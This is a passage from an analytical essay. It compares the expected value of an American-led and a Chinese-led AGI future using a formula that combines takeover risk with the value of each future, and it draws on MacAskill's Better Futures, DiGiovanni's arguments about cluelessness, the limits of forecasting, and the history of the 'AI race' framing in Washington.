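Someone who thinks a Chinese-led future is worth a quarter as much as an American-led one, and puts the takeover risk under a Chinese lead at 20%, would prefer a Chinese lead only if the risk under an American lead were above 80%. If they thought the Chinese-led future was worth four fifths as much, that threshold would fall to 36%.

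Some people think the two futures are worth about the same. A commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argues that the differences between human political systems are negligible beside a superintelligence. D then comes entirely from the difference in takeover risk. If both futures are worth 0.5 and China's risk is ten percentage points higher, D is 0.05.

### Two ways to divide the same total

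The LessWrong commenter who blamed takeover for two fifths of the harm of a Chinese win was splitting D into a safety part and a ruler part. The formula allows more than one such split. Another correct version is:

D = (m(China) − m(US)) × v(US) + (1 − m(China)) × (v(US) − v(China))

Suppose the takeover risk is 0.40 under an American lead and 0.48 under a Chinese one, and a future under human control is worth 0.50 and 0.385 respectively. The first part of D is 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.04, and the second is 0.52 × 0.115 ≈ 0.06. D is therefore about 0.10, split in the commenter's proportions.

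The version used until now multiplies the extra takeover risk by v(China) instead of v(US). With the same inputs, it gives 0.03 for safety and 0.07 for the ruler, so safety's share falls from 40% to 31%, but the total doesn't change. In this example, a Chinese lead makes takeover more likely and also makes survival less valuable. The v(US) version counts the overlap between these two effects under safety, and the v(China) version counts it under the ruler.

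The choice of split matters more when the takeover risks are far apart. With risks of 40% and 60%, and futures worth 0.6 and 0.4, safety accounts for 40% of D under one split and 60% under the other. Someone who says safety is "most of" D may only be using a different split.

### Whether value keeps growing with resources

The inputs called w depend on moral assumptions as well as on predictions about governments. One moral question is whether a future with twice the resources, used equally well, is twice as good. Some people think it is. Others think value levels off, so once a civilisation has enough flourishing lives and variety, more galaxies add very little.

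In Romeo Dean's story of a Chinese victory, China keeps 95% of the galaxies and gives 5% to everyone else. A reader who values a Chinese-held galaxy at 0.05 and thinks value grows in proportion to resources would score that future at only about 0.10. Another reader might have the same doubts about China but think that value levels off, so that using 1% of the galaxies well already achieves 90% of the best possible value. For that reader, the donated 5% alone lifts the future above 0.9, and what China does with the rest matters little unless it is horrible.

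An American victory can't score above 1, so it could be about 0.9 better than the Chinese one for the first kind of reader but less than 0.1 better for the second, even if both have the same low opinion of the CCP.

The two readers would also bargain differently. If they could have either a guaranteed 40% of the galaxies or an even chance of all or none, the first would gamble, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. The second would take the 40%, which is worth more than 0.9 to them. If value levels off, dividing space with a rival sacrifices little value, and fighting for all of it is reckless. Someone who thinks value grows without limit has more reason to want outright victory, though a high enough risk of war or takeover would change that.

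### MacAskill's case that most futures fall short

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century without losing nearly everything, but that the average future in which it survives would be worth less than 10% of the best feasible one. He uses 80% and 10% to compare reducing the risk with improving the futures in which humanity survives. Removing the 20% risk entirely would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, of the best feasible future's value. Making every future in which humanity survives as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising the average value of those futures from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as removing the risk.

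These figures show how much room there is for improvement, but MacAskill admits that nobody knows how easy any of that improvement would be to achieve. He therefore claims only that improving good futures is in the same range of priority as preventing catastrophe.

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The ship is likely to arrive if the island is large, if the crew navigates well, or if some of the crew can go ahead in smaller boats. They think the island is small, meaning that only a narrow range of futures is near-best. They argue this partly by treating the value of a future as a product of many factors, so doing badly on any one of them ruins the whole.

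Multiplying in this way can turn a mild preference for one country into a large one. Suppose ten things determine how good a future is, and an American-led future scores 0.8 on each while a Chinese-led one scores 0.7. Averaging the ten scores gives 0.8 and 0.7. Multiplying them gives about 0.11 and 0.03, which makes the American-led future almost four times as good, although the absolute gap shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.08.

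With a hundred factors instead of ten, the American future would be over 600,000 times as good as the Chinese one, but both would be worth almost nothing. Nobody knows how many factors there are or whether they are independent, so we can't use this model to determine how large D is. If every factor is positive, the score can't be negative, so the model also leaves out futures full of suffering.

MacAskill's 10% figure makes D smaller in absolute terms. If the decisive-lead case keeps its takeover risks but the two futures are worth 0.10 and 0.025 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, D falls from 0.56 to 0.07. Doubling the value of the American future, from 0.10 to 0.20, would add 0.09, so on these numbers what the winner does matters more than which nation wins.

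Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider whether people with the right moral views could impose them by force, but see no reason why such people would be more likely to win a fight. The same is true of a race to build AI, where winning depends on chips, electricity and engineers. MacAskill prefers to aim for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society could reach a near-best future without having settled in advance what that is. Extinction risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully while keeping many options open. An American lead with divided power fits that description better than rule by the CCP, but an American dictatorship wouldn't, and a stable balance between several countries might fit best.

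He also credits Philip Trammell with observing that a world that needs saving from catastrophe is probably badly coordinated, and so has worse prospects even after someone saves it. This affects the safety term because an American lead that prevented a takeover would do so in such worlds. If those worlds are worth half the average, the safety term in the two-fifths example falls from 0.04 to 0.02.

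**Suffering.** In draft work, MacAskill estimates that suffering should weigh about four to ten times as much as an equal amount of happiness. A future that devoted 90% of its resources to good lives and 10% to equally intense misery would score 0.8 if the two had equal weight, 0.5 if suffering had a weight of four, and −0.1, slightly worse than extinction, if it had a weight of ten. Each percentage point of resources that a ruler moved from happiness to misery would lower the score by 0.05 at a weight of four and by 0.11 at a weight of ten. Small differences between the two countries in how they would treat prisoners or digital minds could then outweigh large differences in how well everyone else lived. MacAskill expects deliberate harm to be less common than missed opportunity, so he thinks reducing suffering on this scale is probably a lower priority than making good futures better, though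 he is far from certain.

### If only people alive today count

Many people care about their families, their country and everyone alive today, but not about how many people live a billion years from now. For them the scale could run from 0 (everyone alive today is killed) to 1 (everyone alive today gets a long, free and prosperous life).

OscarD worries most that moral progress would stop in a Chinese-led future. That would do the most harm over an immense period, and much less to people alive today. For them, the persecution he thought too small to matter in the long-run total is much more important, because ten million victims are about one in 800 of the people alive now.

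If such a reader puts an American-led future at 0.9 and a Chinese-led one at 0.7, with takeover risks of 10% and 20%, D is 0.25, less than half the 0.56 in the decisive-lead case. The extra takeover risk accounts for 28% to 36% of D, depending on how D is split, compared with at most 14% in the decisive-lead case.

This reader also has a reason to dislike delay. About 60 million people die each year. If an obedient superintelligence could end most deaths from disease and old age, a ten-year pause would lead to the deaths of roughly 7% of the people alive when it began, which is about as bad for them as seven extra percentage points of takeover risk. A longtermist would accept the same pause for a much smaller reduction in risk. So the two would disagree about the value of a leader who is willing to pause, even if they agreed that the leader would do it.

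### Forecasts and surveys

*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a June 2026 essay, describes the belief that American laboratories must win as accepted wisdom in the West, though its writer reports having seen no survey on the subject. The closest evidence it offers is a Gallup poll in which the United States and China both had negative net approval around the world. The poll measures how people feel about the two governments now, and someone could disapprove of both while thinking one would handle superintelligence far worse.

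None of the estimates above relies on a forecasting question or expert survey about how good the future would be under each leading nation, though someone may have asked such a question. MacAskill cites surveys and forecasting exercises for the chance of survival, but offers only arguments about the value of the future after that.

A forecasting platform would struggle to estimate how much it matters which nation leads. Forecasters improve by finding out whether they were right, and they will never learn how the whole future turned out. At most one country will lead at the critical moment, so nobody will observe the alternative. A forecaster told to suppose that China leads would also infer other things, such as the slow AI progress that accompanies a Chinese win in Dean's scenarios. Subtracting one conditional forecast from the other therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of the leader.

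Forecasters could more usefully answer questions about the inputs. They might estimate the chance that the United States still has competitive elections in 2040 if an American company builds the first AI able to automate research, or the chance that a rival catches up within a year. Those questions would eventually have answers, which would help in estimating m and c but much less in estimating w.

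Experienced forecasters disagree widely even about takeover risk, but disagreement among low estimates has little effect on D. If the futures are worth 0.8 and 0.2, c is 1 and both leaders carry the same risk, raising that risk a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, lowers D only from 0.60 to 0.54. Differences among high estimates matter more, since D falls from 0.30 to 0.018 as the risk rises from 50% to 97%.

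### Whether anyone can make the comparison

In *Why intuitive comparisons of large-scale impact are unjustified* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people shouldn't trust their judgment at all on questions like this one. He contrasts such questions with whether eating a sandwich will kill you. People can be confident it won't, because they understand how eating works and have a long record of eating safely. They have no such understanding of civilisation after superintelligence, and no record of successfully steering one.

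DiGiovanni thinks people trying to benefit the far future today should expect to be missing considerations as important as those people in the Middle Ages would have missed. He borrows the comparison from Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, who imagine medieval people with the same aim. They would probably have missed the importance of science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. DiGiovanni adds examples of his own. People in effective altruism have become less sure that an American AGI project would be much better than a Chinese one. In 2024, many people worried about AI came to favor nationalising American AI projects in order to beat China. If China was unlikely to have enough computing power to build AGI first, the main effect of nationalising might have been a higher risk of a coup.

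He concludes that estimates like V(US) should be intervals. For example, someone might be able to say only that the American takeover risk is between 5% and 50%, the Chinese risk between 10% and 50%, w(US) between 0.3 and 0.8, and w(China) between 0.1 and 0.6. With c at 1, an American lead is then worth between 0.15 and 0.76 and a Chinese lead between 0.05 and 0.54, so D could be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.71.

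DiGiovanni means that the evidence doesn't determine any one value in that range, rather than that more thought would find the true one. On this view, neither lead is better, and they aren't equally good either. If they were equal, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice, but two incomparable options stay incomparable after a small improvement to one of them.

In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) restates the argument in three steps. First, to prefer one action for the sake of its total consequences, a person needs some reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves, who could add up all those consequences, would prefer it too. Second, a person whose understanding of the consequences is vague enough has no such reason. Third, everyone's understanding is that vague for any two actions. He accepts that people can still choose for other reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

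Some critics, including MacAskill, reply that unknown consequences are as likely to be good as bad and should cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether they are good or bad is no reason to think they balance exactly, and that discovering one new consideration would upset the balance. Others point out that forecasters beat chance on wars and elections without listing every possible cause. DiGiovanni thinks those questions involve familiar human behavior, and that skill at forecasting them may not carry over to a world with a new kind of intelligent being. Another reply is that people have to choose something. He agrees, but says that having to choose doesn't give them a reason to prefer one option.

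The Effective Altruism Forum ran a contest for objections in August 2026. Aldred (2026), in *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, reports that it drew 76 essays and that the three judges, including DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, argued that preferences can come in degrees. He suggested dividing the distance between the midpoints of two intervals by the sum of their half-widths. A result of 1 or more means the intervals don't overlap.

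For the intervals above, the midpoints are 0.455 and 0.295 and the result is 0.29, a mild preference for an American lead. But one judge objected that the edges of such intervals are hopelessly fuzzy, and small changes to them can change the result a lot. If the first interval runs from 0.05 to 0.70 and the second from 0.10 to 0.64, no endpoint moves by more than 0.1, but the result falls to about 0.01.

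A better defence of the comparison is that D can have a definite sign even when its size is unknown. If an American lead makes takeover no more likely and makes the future under human control better, D is positive whatever the exact numbers are. DiGiovanni himself notes that people know the Eiffel Tower is taller than the Louvre without knowing either height. Treating the American and Chinese takeover risks as unrelated also exaggerates the range, because if alignment turns out to be hard, it will be hard in both countries.

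He would presumably reply that some unknown consideration could reverse either ranking, and this debate has already produced candidates. Victor Shih's interview persuaded the June essay's writer that the Party might be better at stopping a dangerous AI. Wei Dai's worry about Western belief in hell gave him a reason to prefer the CCP, though a survey later gave some evidence against that reason. A mild preference for an American lead can still be reasonable, but a precise D, or great confidence in its sign, is much harder to defend.

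### How the idea of a race spread in Washington

People in Washington have said for almost a decade that America must win, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of them took the claim from the same sources.

According to Transformer, American fears about Chinese AI date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

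Separately, researchers worried about AI safety noticed that advanced AI needs enormous numbers of chips, so controlling chips could be a way to control AI. A 2018 report on the malicious use of AI drew attention to this. Its contributors included Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, describes how, in 2021 and 2022, concern about anyone misusing AI became concern about China in particular.

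In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022. Some of the officials behind them had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the idea of a decisive strategic advantage became a more dramatic justification for the controls.

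Trump's advisers kept the word "race" but dropped much of that reasoning. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI would arrive soon as a harmful distraction that events had all but disproved. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, described winning as getting the world to run on American technology. In the formula, c was high for Biden's officials and is low for some of Trump's advisers. This helps explain why the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China and the Trump administration was more willing to allow them.

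An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, distinguishes these views by comparing two nuclear races. It would have mattered enormously if Nazi Germany had built the atomic bomb first in the Second World War. It is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made much difference in the Cold War. People who call AI a race should say which kind they mean. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* suggests that few do, since neither governments nor companies have a clear picture of what winning would look like.

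The people promoting the race often benefit from it. A campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI plan. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

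The critics also have connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The Cairo Review's essayist has written with Graylin about the race, so their similar conclusions aren't independent.

None of this shows that c is low. People can profit from a true belief, and starting a fund didn't make Aschenbrenner's arguments about weapons and automated research any better or worse. But if a hundred officials learned the idea from the same few essays, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the essays themselves. One commenter under the June 2026 essay thinks the idea of a decisive advantage is badly underexamined and that most people who discuss it are "utterly vibing".

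Beijing's published plans also don't fit this account well. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want AGI, but their companies have much less money than their American competitors.

Belief in a decisive race can also change the quantities being estimated. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. In 2017 Dario Amodei said that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", though he now argues for keeping China behind. Trump's AI plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance, appeared while Samm Sacks, a China specialist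 at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.
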